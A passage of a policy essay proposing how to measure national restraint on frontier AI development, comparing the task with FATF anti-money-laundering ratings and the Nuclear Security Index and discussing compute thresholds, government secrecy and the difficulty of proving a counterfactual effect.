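No limit in force caps how capable a model a company may train. The one recent delay in training was Anthropic's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is a real change, since the Future of Life Institute had observed in July that no company was committed to slowing down first. But it is not evidence of restraint by the United States, because no government required the delay or could punish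 Anthropic for ending it early.

### Money laundering: separate ratings for laws and results

Other fields have found ways round some of these problems. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, rates each country on whether its laws meet 40 recommendations. It separately rates how well the country's system works in practice, on 11 outcomes such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers and confiscate their profits. Assessors visit the country, question officials and banks, and ask for case records. They judge the results against the country's risks, so a small island with a large offshore banking sector is expected to do more than one without.

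In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to make them work. A single score would have hidden that difference. The FATF can also give powerful members low ratings. In 2016 it gave the United States the lowest possible rating on preventing criminals from hiding behind companies, though it gave the highest on confiscating criminal profits.

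Applied to frontier AI, this method would score the EU well on its law and much lower on results, at least until the AI Office orders a company to change something. The World Bank's B-READY project similarly separates rules from practice.

Governments have a strong reason to let FATF assessors in, because the FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses and banks treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. No AI index has this power. Rewarding enforcement can also lead to abuse. Some governments used the FATF's standards as an excuse to restrict charities, which is partly why the FATF revised its recommendation on non-profits in 2023. A government could similarly punish an AI company it disliked and present this as restraint.

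### Nuclear security: a separate ranking for states with dangerous material

The Nuclear Security Index, published since 2012 by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, deals with the capability problem by ranking countries in two groups. The first holds at least one kilogram of material usable in nuclear weapons, and the second, which includes many more countries, holds less or none. The index assesses the first group on how they protect their material and the second mainly on whether they support international efforts and avoid becoming havens for smugglers. A similar AI index would put Norway in the second group, so that its laws on frontier AI would not be mistaken for restraint on a developer.

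Countries in the first group also score lower if they hold more nuclear material or keep producing it. The Oxford Insights and AGILE indices instead give countries points for having more AI. A country can leave the first group by getting rid of its material. The group shrank from 32 countries in 2012 to 22 in 2018, and each departure is a documented case of a country giving up its material.

AI capability is harder to count than uranium because a company can copy a trained model in hours and anyone can download an open one. The EU and California set rough thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training (10^25 arithmetic operations in the EU and 10^26 in California), but more efficient methods can produce a dangerous model below either threshold. Index makers who used such a threshold would have to revise it often.

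### What a new measure could take from existing proposals

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, published in 2026, has some of the features needed to measure restraint on catastrophic risk, but it assesses only written policy. It examines whether a country's laws and policies govern serious AI risks and whether the responsible institutions can carry them out. It records legal force separately from clarity and resources. It lists computing power, the size of the economy and the AI workforce as background and does not score them.

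A measure of restraint could combine this kind of legal analysis with a capability threshold and a separate rating for results. Norway would be listed as having no frontier developer to restrain. The American entry would list the Commerce Department's orders, the state laws and the voluntary accord, with the evidence for each part of the test. Assessors would have to update the measure more often than the existing indices, because an order like the one on Fable 5 can take effect and end between editions.

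### Secrecy, missing evidence and a very short list

Governments keep much of the relevant information secret, especially on military AI, and companies rarely reveal which models they decided not to build. The Nuclear Security Index has the same difficulty with physical security such as guards and fences, so it relies largely on published laws and regulations. This approach is workable, but it means measuring stated policies and binding rules again. Assessors could do better if governments gave them access to confidential files. Without that access, the accurate entry is "not verified", because a zero would treat secrecy as recklessness and a clean record would reward it.

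It is also hard to prove what would have happened without a limit. The Fable 5 order is an easy case because the model was already on sale, but the effect of Anthropic's delay is harder to establish. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. By mid-2026 the best Chinese models were about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, so a Chinese company might release something similar if Washington kept a model off the market for longer than that.

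The effect condition can also lead an assessor to underrate a law that works well. If a penalty is so credible that no company risks incurring it, there may be no incident to record. The assessor could accept other evidence, such as a company's internal plans from before and after the law, or treat the lack of an incident as a gap in the evidence instead of a failure of the law. Dropping the condition would be worse, because a government could then claim to have prevented almost anything.

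The objection to a ranking is stronger, because with four countries in the group, a government could truthfully announce that it was in the world's top four for restraint while doing nothing. Including states that control essential supplies, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would bring the group to only about eight. The Netherlands has no company in the Future of Life Institute's index, but in 2019 its government declined to renew a licence that ASML needed to ship its most advanced chipmaking machine to China. The country gave up a valuable sale, which none of GIRAI's 38 indicators would record. The countries in this larger group would also be restraining different things, so a page of evidence on each would be more useful than a ranking.
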